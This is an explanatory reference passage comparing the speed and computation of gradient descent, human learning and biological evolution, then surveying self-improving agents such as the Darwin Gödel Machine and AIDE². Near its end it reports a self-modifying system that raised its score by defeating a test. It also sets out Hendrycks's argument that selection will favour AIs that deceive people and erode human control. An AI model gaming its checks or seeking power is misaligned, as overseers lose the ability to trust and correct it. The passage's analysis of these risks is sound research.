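1. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years.
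2. Natural selection makes one update per generation.
3. If a ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture permanently, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

The figure depends on its assumptions. If a millionth of the learning survives instead, the advantage falls to about 1,000. The calculation also treats one update in a brain as worth at least as much as a generation of selection, even though selection influences the choice of every parent in a population. But Pope's explanation only requires the advantage to be large.

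Ordinary AI training has no such bottleneck. Developers put much of their computing power into one large training run and keep the model, rather than doing millions of long runs, deleting the results and then slightly adjusting the learning algorithm. Pope doubted that all the computing used to tune GPT-4 would equal that used in its final training run.

That guess may have been too low. The research organisation Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of the research computing at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Those totals cover all kinds of research, not just tuning. Pope's argument still holds, because the imbalance in animals is about a billion to one.

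One could also reply that developers often train new models from scratch, which throws away earlier learning too. Pope answers that each leading model uses several times as much computing as the one before, so reusing the old computing would add little. The bottleneck does exist when frozen models are in use, because they lose what they pick up in a session unless some software saves it. Letting such learning accumulate could be valuable, but it would hardly repeat the jump humans made, because the models already start with much of human culture.

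### Time, updates and data

The table compares natural selection since the first nervous systems with one person's learning up to age 20 and with one large training run. The figures are rough, and several depend on assumptions.

| Yardstick | Natural selection | One person's learning | One large training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | About 320 million years | 20 years | About 3 months |
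| Updates | About 320 million generations, at one a year | 1.2 billion, at two a second | Roughly 100,000 to a few million steps |
| Data | Differences in numbers of descendants | About 220 million words, at 30,000 a day | About 225 billion words (GPT-3) |
| Computation | About 10<sup>41</sup> operations | About 10<sup>24</sup> operations | About 10<sup>27</sup> operations (largest estimate) |

Gradient descent does best when measured by calendar time, but its lead is shrinking slightly because developers have been making training runs longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training scale since 2018 to longer runs.

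The number of updates doesn't show which process improves faster, because the updates are so different. A training run with a million steps in three months takes a step about every eight seconds, roughly 100 million times as often as humans produce a new generation. The brain, as Pope describes it, updates 16 times as often as that run. But one training step averages over millions of words, one brain update may concern a single sound, and one generation changes a whole population.

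Gradient descent uses data much less efficiently than people do. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro report that reading GPT-3's training text would take a person about 2,855 years without a break. They got this figure from a chatbot, but it is right for 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) at 200 a minute. By the table's estimate, GPT-3 read about a thousand times as many words as a person has heard or read by the age of 20. People also learn from sights, sounds and touch, so the gap in total data is smaller.

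There is no fair way to count evolution's data. Buckman describes ancestral experience as compressed into DNA, but that experience affected selection only through how many descendants those ancestors left.

### Computation

In a 2020 report, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI capable of transforming the world. She used the human brain as proof that some amount is enough, but it isn't obvious which computation counts as the brain's training. As Epoch AI explains, Cotra therefore considered six answers, which she called biological anchors. The evolution anchor is all the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons, and the lifetime anchor is the computation one human brain performs as it matures.

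Cotra calculated the evolution anchor by multiplying two estimates. She took the time since early animals with neurons as about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or 320 million years, and estimated that the nervous systems of all the animals alive at any one time perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second. The product is 10<sup>41</sup> operations, compared with only about 10<sup>24</sup> for the lifetime anchor. Cotra regarded the evolution anchor as an upper bound, since an intelligent designer should be able to find a method that needs less computation than evolution used.

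*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) used a thermodynamic approach to derive an upper bound of 1.79 × 10<sup>40</sup>, less than a fifth of Cotra's figure. The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that the total could instead be too low, because repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' surroundings.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had made a similar estimate earlier:

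1. The world contains about 10<sup>19</sup> insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10<sup>5</sup>, that makes 10<sup>24</sup> neurons.
2. A tenfold allowance for all other animals raises the total to 10<sup>25</sup>.
3. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 operations in a very simple model, over a million in a realistic one and up to 10<sup>10</sup> in the most detailed. Models that simplify whole groups of neurons might need only one to ten.
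4. The computer has to get through a billion years of evolution in one year, so it must run a billion times faster than life.

They conclude that the computer would need to perform between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. (Judging by the numbers they list, the lower end seems to be 10<sup>34</sup>, but a factor of a thousand matters little in a range this wide.) The computer must sustain this speed for a year, so the total is about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> operations. Cotra's figure lies towards the lower end.

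Shulman and Bostrom also explain why an engineer could probably manage with much less computation. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, whereas much of natural selection went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Large brains use energy and delay maturity, so selection often worked against them. The same lethal mutations also kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which.

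The largest training runs fall far short of these totals. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The database's figures cover both pretraining and fine-tuning. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch estimates them from details such as hardware when developers don't publish them. About half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest, so a larger run may already exist.

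Very capable models can also take much less computation. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That limit includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

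GPT-6 Astra's training therefore took about 940 times as much computation as the lifetime anchor, but about a hundred-trillionth of the evolution anchor. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued, which is far from certain, a single training run would reach the evolution anchor in about 20 years.

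### The head start from human text

A language model doesn't start from nothing, because its training text comes from people, whose brains evolved and whose knowledge is a product of culture. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro include this in their mapping by describing human text as the environment in which the model evolves. Unlike the environments of early animals, this text contains explanations of subjects such as arithmetic.

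Pope's estimate gives a crude idea of how much this matters. If culture advances 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution, 10,000 years of culture equal a billion years of evolution. A model that absorbs the written results in three months gets most of that progress without having to repeat it. Its billionfold lead over evolution in calendar time may therefore mostly reflect how fast culture advances and how fast its results can be copied.

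Adding the computation behind the head start to the model's total still leaves it far below evolution's. About 100 billion people have ever lived. At 10<sup>24</sup> operations each, their brains performed about 10<sup>35</sup> in total, which is 100 million times as much as the largest training run but only a millionth of the evolution anchor. But those brains had to evolve first. If the model's total also includes the computation used to evolve them, it can't be smaller than evolution's, because evolution's computation is part of it.

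This is a strong objection to the claim that gradient descent repeated evolution's work in a few months. It is weaker against a comparison with a child, who also starts with an evolved brain and learns from other people. Byrnes mentions a related advantage of engineers over early humans, for whom sharing ideas and listening to them were each pointless without the other.

Gradient descent can sometimes work without human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than the best existing chess programs after a few hours of playing itself. But people had given it the rules and designed the learning algorithm, and chess is far simpler than the world in which brains evolved. Nobody has trained a generally capable model without human data, so we don't know how long that would take.

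### Why observers always find that evolution succeeded

Cotra's anchor relies on evolution having produced human intelligence once. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this is little evidence of how difficult it was. Whether intelligence evolves on every planet with life or on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, anyone who wonders about it will live on a planet where it evolved.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason from such evidence, and Shulman and Bostrom illustrate two approaches with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. One of them learns that their room is among the first ten.

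- The **self-sampling assumption** tells people to reason as if they were a random sample of all the observers like them. Before seeing the number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and after tails only 1% are, so the number makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.
- The **self-indication assumption** adds that one's own existence favours hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails 100 times as likely before the person sees the number. Seeing it then cancels this advantage, and heads and tails are equally likely.

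Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the evolution of intelligence on Earth is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because all evolved observers find that it evolved on their planet. Adding the self-indication assumption makes easy evolution vastly more probable, even against overwhelming evidence to the contrary, because easy evolution would produce more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people would object to settling a question about biology this way.

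Some biological evidence is useful even with self-sampling alone. Observers must find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they need not find it in other lineages. Octopuses remember, communicate visually and use tools, although their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became intelligent separately from our line. Memory and tool use therefore probably did not require extraordinary luck once there were animals with simple nervous systems.

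All these animals, however, inherited the nervous system from the same ancestor, so it did not evolve independently in each of them. None of them reached human-level intelligence, so the last steps could have been very improbable. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, but not all of them.

This weakens the evolution anchor as an upper bound. If evolution succeeds on one planet in a million, a reliable search would need about 10<sup>47</sup> operations instead of 10<sup>41</sup>. However, gradient descent would compare even more favourably with natural selection, because Earth's history would make natural selection look faster than it usually is. The objection matters less for the feasibility of AI than it did in 2012, because engineers have since built very capable models without repeating evolution.

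### How large the advantage is

Gradient descent is about a billion times faster in calendar time than natural selection was on Earth, and it uses about 100 trillion times less computation. If we use Shulman and Bostrom's range instead of Cotra's anchor, it uses between about 300 billion and 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> times less computation. These figures compare processes with different results, because a language model's abilities differ from a person's. They also leave out the time and computation that went into producing the human-written text that language models are trained on.

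Most of this advantage could come from the fact that evolution doesn't aim at intelligence, rather than from gradients. If an engineer could cut the computation needed for evolutionary search by 10 orders of magnitude, the advantage would fall from a factor of 100 trillion to about 10,000. With a cut of 25 orders, evolutionary search would need less computation than gradient-based training. Direct experiments are a better guide to the value of gradients themselves. In the test by Sarkar and colleagues, gradients reduced the GPU-hours needed for a small language model by a factor of roughly 180.

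Gradient descent has no such general advantage over human learning. A large training run takes about 1/80 of the twenty years a person spends growing up, but it uses roughly a thousand times as much text and, for GPT-6 Astra, nearly a thousand times as much computation.

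## Systems that modify themselves

Gradient descent changes a model's weights, but not the rule for adjusting them or the code around the model, which people write and revise. A system that modifies itself could do some of this work without them. If each improvement made the next one easier to find, progress might speed up.

### What a system can change

A language model in use is only one part of a larger system. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, sort self-modifying systems by the part they change:

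| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompts, the text that a model reads before it answers | In a method called Self-Refine, a model criticises its own answer and writes a new one |
| Memory | An agent builds up a library of skills or tools for later tasks |
| Weights | A system called GENOME applies mutation and selection to small sets of added weights, much as evolution strategies do |
| Surrounding code | An agent rewrites the program that controls its tools and the order of its work |

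A system may also change how it looks for improvements. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mention HyperAgents, a system that can rewrite the routine that proposes its rewrites. This kind of change matters most for the question of speed because it affects all later improvements.

A system can modify itself without improving. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their own code only to avoid detection. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy therefore distinguishes such changes from weak and strong recursive self-improvement. In the weak kind, a system gets better at its tasks while its method of improving stays the same. In the strong kind, the method improves too. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, who adopt this classification, think no system in use has convincingly achieved the strong kind.

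### Good, Farmer and Belin, and the Gödel machine

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could also design better machines. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may only hold steady, or even slow, as the designers get better.

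In 1991 Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin expected that control over the evolution of artificial organisms could pass from people to the organisms themselves, as Lo and Zhao recount in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026). They thought this evolution would be far faster than biological evolution because artificial organisms could pass on what they had learned (Lamarckian inheritance), and because their innovations would come from design rather than random variation. The bank experiment of Tablan and colleagues supports part of the first reason, since one model could use rules that another had written. The second reason resembles Turing's hope that an experimenter would think of useful changes instead of waiting for lucky ones.

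The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out the strictest version of a self-improving machine in the 2000s and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. A Gödel machine works as follows:

1. One part of its program works on the task, while another searches for mathematical proofs.
2. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its goal and whatever its designer knows about the environment.
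3. The search looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now has a higher expected value than leaving the code alone and searching further.
4. When the machine finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

The design is so strict because it compares each rewrite with further searching. The machine won't accept a small improvement now if its axioms imply that waiting for a better one would bring a greater benefit. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the axioms, because a machine with a false description of its environment can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

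### Why later systems test changes instead of proving them

The one-weight model from the start of this reference could prove that a change was useful because it could calculate the best learning rate from its error formula. No such formula exists for an agent built around a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new tool for testing code, which may suit one arrangement of the agent but confuse the agent in another, depending on how its model was trained and what task it faces. A proof that the tool was useful would have to account for billions of weights and every task the agent might meet.

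Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement. Suppose, for example, that a rewrite makes the system run some program X first and then do its work twice as well. The rewrite is an improvement if X eventually stops, but if X runs forever, the system never gets to its work. A procedure that could decide whether every such rewrite is an improvement could also decide whether any given program stops, which Turing showed in 1936 is impossible.

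This second limit is probably less important in practice. A Gödel machine only needs to find some rewrites that it can prove useful; it doesn't need to evaluate every one. The lack of a usable formula is a greater obstacle, because it affects almost every change an engineer would want to make.

Later systems therefore try a change and measure the result, which is easier than proving that the change helps but less certain. If an agent can solve half of all coding tasks of a certain kind, its score on a sample of 60 will typically be off by about 6.5 percentage points. An experimenter would need to test two agents on about 20,000 tasks each to show reliably that one is a percentage point better than the other. Turing called natural selection a slow method for measuring advantages, and tests are also slow when the advantages are small.

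### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, keeps a population of programs written to solve the same problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model "mutates" some of the better programs by rewriting parts of their code. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, then scores the new programs, and the best become the parents of the next ones. This is selection in Godfrey-Smith's sense, acting on variation that is already biased towards useful changes.

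AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists other uses, including scheduling work in data centres and designing computer circuits. AlphaEvolve also came close to self-improvement when it sped up code used to train Gemini, the family of language models it uses to generate changes to code. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

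That feedback is weak, because training a model 1% faster doesn't make it a better programmer. AlphaEvolve also did not change its own search procedure, language model or evaluators. People had to write a problem statement and a first program for each task, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions.

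### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The system built by Zhang, Hu and colleagues does change itself. It begins with one coding agent: a language model with frozen weights and a program that gives it two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scores raise an agent's chance, having many offspring lowers it, and no agent's chance is zero.
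2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its code.
4. The new agent takes a coding test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000 in language model fees. The agents had learned to view files by line, replace short passages instead of whole files, and make several attempts before choosing one.

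A second run used Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole test. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the winner's ability, which probably explains part of the difference. Most of the gain was still real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, and it still did better than the first agent when the researchers gave both a different language model.

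In one comparison, the first agent did all the rewriting and progress soon tapered off, so the later agents seem to have been better at making improvements. Progress was also slower in a second comparison, which had no archive, so each new agent could only build on the latest version. Twice in the best agent's line of descent, a version scored worse than its parent but later led to a better one. A Gödel machine would have had to prove the value of those versions in advance.

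The language model, the coding test and the rules for choosing parents all stayed fixed. The agent could rewrite its tools and workflow but not the process of selection, much like an organism that can alter its own genes but not its environment.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that chooses parents by estimating how well an agent and all its descendants (its clade) perform. It does this because an agent with a high score may have disappointing offspring. It therefore selects mainly for evolvability, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine selects mainly for performance. This change is useful only if performance and evolvability do not always go together.

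### AIDE²

Srikanth and colleagues at Weco, a company that makes AI research agents, built AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves the code for a task, such as training a model to make predictions, until it has spent a fixed sum of money. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's own code. The system grades each new version on data that the research agent never sees and keeps it only if it beats the best grade so far.

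In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The grade of Weco's own agent, the product of two years of human work, was 0.749. Because high grades can be partly luck, the researchers also tested the agents on tasks that had played no part in the selection:

| Test | First agent | Final agent | Weco's human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|
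| Programming contests (performance rating) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine learning competitions (average percentile) | 67.8 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| Machine learning research code (improvement) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting (gain in skill) | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

The final agent clearly beat the first one. Its lead over the human-engineered agent was convincing in programming contests and fairly large in weather forecasting, though the forecasting result comes from one task and three attempts. In the other two tests, the lead was too small to mean much.

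One useful change was a rule for switching strategies when progress stalls. Another replaced the agent's full history with a short summary, which made its prompts up to 50 times shorter and left more money for further attempts. The final agent also contained a rule against choosing candidates that scored high by luck, but inspection showed that the rule had never changed a choice. It had been passed on along with useful changes, as a neutral mutation can spread when it shares a genome with a useful one.

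Both language models, the tasks and the rule for accepting rewrites stayed fixed. More importantly, although the research agent improved, the agent that rewrote it was always Weco's human-engineered one.

The researchers therefore ran what they call an ignition test. The best agent from the first half of the run did the rewriting in three new runs of 50 steps, and the human-engineered agent did it in three others. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively, so there was no sign that the improved agent was a better improver. Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive, and more runs would have been too expensive. The result doesn't contradict that of the Darwin Gödel Machine, where improved agents had only to outdo a very simple first agent. Together, the two experiments suggest that self-improvement has made agents better improvers than a very simple starting agent,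 but not yet better than one that experts built.

### Agents in OpenAI's research

AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine change the code around a model, but agents at AI companies now do part of the work of changing the models themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much of that work they do. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

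Success rates varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that delivers a model's answers to users. The work is also expensive. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that top researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day.

A doubling in seven months is fast, but a success rate of 46% doesn't mean research goes twice as fast. If agents did 46% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would speed up by a factor of 1/0.54, or about 1.9. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and they probably keep the ones that seem unsuitable for agents. But an agent that fails may still save its user some time.

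OpenAI's agents come closer to strong self-improvement than AIDE² does, because their work can affect the weights and training methods of later models. But people still set the goals, assign the tasks and decide what goes into the next model.

### Evidence that the loops level off

Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points to a system's ability, and each later round adds 80% as much as the one before. The total gain approaches 50 points but never exceeds it. If each later round instead adds 110% as much as the one before, the first ten rounds add about 159 points in total, and the gains keep growing. Good's intelligence explosion requires each round to add more than the one before.

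The evidence so far mostly points to a ratio below 1. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that Self-Refine stops helping after a few rounds. Without outside information about what is right, language models often fail to correct their own reasoning and can make their answers worse by revising them. When models are trained on their own output, the text they produce becomes less varied with each generation, and even a small share of model-generated text in the training data can stop further data from helping.

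AIDE² slowed down even though it received reliable feedback. It accepted its first two rewrites within six steps, but the other five came about 16 steps apart on average. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that research agents have not yet turned their progress on scientific tasks into lasting gains in their ability to do research.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suspect the cause is a lack of introspection. They argue that a system can fully improve itself only if it can obtain and use an adequate description of its own workings, and that today's models have only partial access to theirs. This limited access may well constrain changes to weights, but it is a less convincing explanation for AIDE², whose code was readable from the start.

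A simpler explanation is that these systems had frozen models. Better tools and habits can bring out more of a model's ability, but they can't add much to it. In programming contests, the final AIDE² agent running the small model Gemini 3 Flash outscored the first agent running the much stronger Claude Fable 5. In machine learning competitions, however, Fable 5 did not clearly do better with the final agent's code than with the first agent's.

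A score that levels off in an experiment also doesn't prove that the system can no longer improve, because a test score can't exceed 100% and has to level off eventually. The experiments lasted days or weeks, and none of them let an agent train a new model. They are good evidence about repeated changes to code and prompts, but weak evidence about a company whose agents help to build each new generation of models.

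### Growth regret

Lo and Zhao ask how much faster adaptation becomes when a population can inherit what it learns or direct its own search. A desert plant illustrates their abstract model. Each seed suits either wet years or dry years. A seed that gets the right kind of year leaves a fixed number of new seeds, and the others die. If 60% of years are wet, what share of a plant's seeds should suit wet years?

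Making every seed a wet-year seed would be fatal, because the first dry year would end the lineage. The best share in the long run is exactly 60%, the same as the probability of a wet year. Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by having any other share its **growth regret**:

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Here *p* is the probability of a wet year and *f* is the share of wet-year seeds. If the climate changes and *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while most plants still have *f* at 0.4, their regret is 0.6 × ln(1.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.667), or about 0.081. A lineage with *f* at 0.6 typically grows about 8% more per generation than these plants, which compounds to a factor of about 2.25 after ten generations.

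Near the best value, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from it. A population therefore has to close about 90% of that distance to cut regret to 1% of its initial level.

### Three ways to adapt

At the time of the change, one plant in 10,000 already has the new best mix. Lo and Zhao then compare three mechanisms:

- **Darwinian evolution.** Every lineage keeps its mix, and natural selection changes only how common each lineage is.
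- **Lamarckian evolution.** The badly adapted lineage also learns, closing a fixed fraction λ of its remaining gap in each generation, and passes the improvement on.
- **Agent-directed evolution.** Before learning, the badly adapted lineage also produces *n* variants of itself. Each closes a random part of the gap, up to a maximum fraction ρ. An evaluator picks the best one.

The adaptation rate, κ, is how quickly regret shrinks in the long run, when each generation multiplies regret by e<sup>−κ</sup>. The main example uses λ = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and one variant per generation.

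| Mechanism | Adaptation rate | Value in the example | Fall in regret per generation | Generations until 1% of regret is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ | 0.162 | 15% | 145 |
| Lamarckian | −2 ln(1 − λ) | 0.211 | 19% | 22 |
| Agent-directed | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G | 0.824 | 56% | 6.2 |

Δ is the initial regret of the badly adapted lineage, which is 0.081. G is the average gain from search. For one variant, G equals 1 + ((1 − ρ)/ρ) ln(1 − ρ), which is 0.307 here.

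The generation counts come from 200,000 simulated histories, but simple arithmetic gives nearly the same results. Under Darwinian evolution, each wet year multiplies the ratio of well-adapted to badly adapted plants by 1.5, and each dry year divides it by 1.5. Raising that ratio from 1 in 9,999 to about 9 to 1 takes 29 more wet years than dry ones. Wet years outnumber dry ones by an average of 0.2 per generation, so this takes about 29/0.2 = 145 generations. Under Lamarckian evolution, the gap shrinks to 90% of its size in each generation, so it takes 22 generations to fall to a tenth of its original size (0.9<sup>22</sup> is just under 0.1). With search, the gap shrinks to about 66% of its size in a typical generation, so it reaches a tenth in slightly fewer than six generations, which rounds up to six.

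More variants help, but with diminishing returns. Five per generation reduce the time from 6.2 generations to 4.1, and twenty reduce it to about 3.7. The time can't fall below three generations, since no variant can close more than half the gap. If a single variant could close the whole gap (ρ = 1), the gain from searching *n* variants would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*n*. Even then, 10,000 variants would bring less than ten times the gain of one.

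Search also uses resources. If each variant takes a twentieth of the resources of a generation of learning, the policy that uses the least in the example is five variants per generation. When variants can close at most a fifth of the gap, the best number falls to three. Less search is better when a problem is harder, because each attempt achieves less.

### When selection has the higher rate

Lamarckian evolution has a higher long-run rate than Darwinian evolution only if λ is greater than 1 − e<sup>−Δ</sup>, which is 0.078 in the example. If learning closes only 1% of the gap per generation (λ = 0.01), the Lamarckian rate is −2 ln(0.99), or 0.020, about an eighth of the Darwinian rate of 0.162. Lamarckian evolution then takes 223 generations to reach 1% of the initial regret, compared with 145 for Darwinian evolution.

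Adding a little learning to selection has slowed adaptation, even though natural selection also operates under Lamarckian evolution. As with the finches that could all learn to open a seed, learning weakens selection against the badly adapted. Summing the well-adapted lineage's shrinking advantage shows that its share of the population typically grows only about 60-fold, from 0.01% to 0.6%. The lineage never takes over, so the population has to finish adapting through slow learning.

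The long-run rate can also be misleading. If λ is 0.05, the Lamarckian rate is 0.103, which is still below the Darwinian one. But learning starts at once, while selection has little effect until a rare lineage becomes common, so the Lamarckian population reaches 1% of its initial regret in about 45 generations. The Lamarckian population is ahead for any practical purpose, since Darwinian evolution would catch up only after roughly 310 generations, when less than a trillionth of the regret was left in either population.

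Selection can also be faster than directed search. If λ is 0.01 and the single variant can close at most 5% of the gap, the agent-directed rate is about 0.071, less than half the Darwinian rate. So Farmer and Belin's prediction holds in this model only if learning or search is effective enough.

### Mutation, misdirected search and the length of a generation

The figure of 145 generations depends heavily on the starting population, because the model has no mutation. If one plant in ten started with the best mix, Darwinian evolution would need only about 60 generations. Each tenfold reduction in that share adds about 28 generations, and if no plant had that mix, selection would never succeed. Real populations, such as HIV in a patient, produce new variants all the time.

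The model also favours directed search by assuming that every variant moves towards the optimum and only the distance is uncertain. Finding the right direction is often the hard part, as the random steps in a space with a million weights showed. AIDE² accepted only seven of its 99 rewrites. If search in Lo and Zhao's example succeeded as rarely and otherwise achieved nothing, the agent-directed population would need about 19 generations instead of 6.2, only slightly fewer than the 22 that learning needs without search. Learning in the model also always moves in the right direction.

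Lo and Zhao also count generations rather than hours. The table converts their results into time for several kinds of generation.

| What counts as a generation | Generations needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lenski's bacteria, 6.6 generations a day | 145 | 22 days |
| HIV, slightly less than two days | 145 | About 9 months |
| Humans, 25 years | 145 | About 3,600 years |
| A rewrite of an agent's code, about two hours as in AIDE² | 6.2 | About 12 hours |
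| A new model, three months of training | 6.2 | About 19 months |

Directed search easily outpaces biological evolution when a generation is a change to some code. But if each generation requires a new training run, bacteria and even HIV would finish first, despite needing more than 20 times as many generations.

Finally, the model contains no recursive self-improvement in the strong sense. As Lo and Zhao acknowledge, the speed of learning, the reach of the variants and their number stay the same throughout. Because the model compares three constant speeds, it can't show whether a system that improved its own search would accelerate or level off. The values of λ and ρ are illustrative, so the figures 145, 22 and 6.2 are not measurements. The model is most useful for showing why inherited learning avoids the long wait for a rare variant to spread.

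### Search aimed at the wrong target

In another version of the model, the evaluator is mistaken about the goal. Search and learning then move the lineage towards the evaluator's target at the same rate as before, and more variants only get it there sooner.

Suppose the best share of wet-year seeds is 60%, but the evaluator scores 80% highest. At the speed of the main example, a lineage that starts at 40% passes the true optimum after about two generations. Its score keeps rising as it moves towards 80%, but its real growth gets worse. At 80%, its regret is 0.105, higher than the 0.081 it started with. A slower search would have taken longer to do the same damage, leaving more time to notice it.

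The population as a whole can still recover, because natural selection depends on how many descendants the plants leave, not on the evaluator's assessment. The rare lineage with the right mix eventually outgrows the one with the mix the evaluator favours. I estimate from the regret formula that this takes roughly 90 generations when the evaluator favours 80%, and about 11,000 when it favours 62%.

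 Small errors in a target do less harm, but selection takes much longer to correct them.

Such a recovery requires that the better lineage already exists and that survival depends on something other than the evaluator. A developer who deletes every low-scoring version meets neither condition. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive would preserve some of those versions, but its scores come from the same test, so the scores wouldn't show which versions were better.

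In practice, at least one self-modifying system has raised its score by defeating a test instead of fixing the fault the test was meant to detect. But more search doesn't always make this more common. Srikanth and colleagues asked their agents to speed up small pieces of code, then checked whether the gains survived when the code ran inside a real training program. The share of cases in which a gain mostly vanished or the code crashed fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the final one, although nobody had selected for this improvement.

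Grading on hidden data may have helped AIDE². About a quarter of the graded rewrites it rejected had beaten the current best agent on the scores agents could see but lost to it on the hidden data. A system that relied on the visible scores would have accepted each of these rewrites and used it as the starting point for the next.

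## Whether evolving machines can be dangerous without high intelligence

AIDE² kept only the rewrites that passed its developers' test, and the developers could stop it at any time. A program that copied itself from computer to computer, with slight variations, would not need anyone's approval to spread. If evolvability and intelligence are separable, such a program could do harm without being intelligent, and people could not detect the danger by testing its intelligence.

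In nature, evolution has often produced harmful things that have no intelligence, such as the rabies virus. The smallpox virus killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. Researchers disagree about whether software could evolve to be similarly harmful while people still decide which programs to copy.

### From selfish AI to evolvable AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition between companies and between armies will favour AI agents that take over human work, deceive people and gain power. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to ML Safety*, sets out the argument in three steps:

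1. Evolution by natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
3. Future AI agents will therefore have selfish tendencies, which will erode human control.

"Selfish" here does not imply intention. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word to AIs that help people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand, because doing so reduces human control.

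Hendrycks's worst outcome, in which humanity loses control of its future, assumes that the agents are more intelligent than people. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels did not make this assumption when they warned about "evolvable AI" in *PNAS* in April 2026. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, defines it as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, they think such AI could become dangerous well before AI matches human intelligence. AI systems and people need some of the same resources, so a system that copies itself efficiently will eventually divert resources that people need to survive.

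This conclusion holds only if nothing else stops the copying first. The comparison with viruses is more convincing because it requires only that a simple replicator can do serious damage before it reaches a limit.

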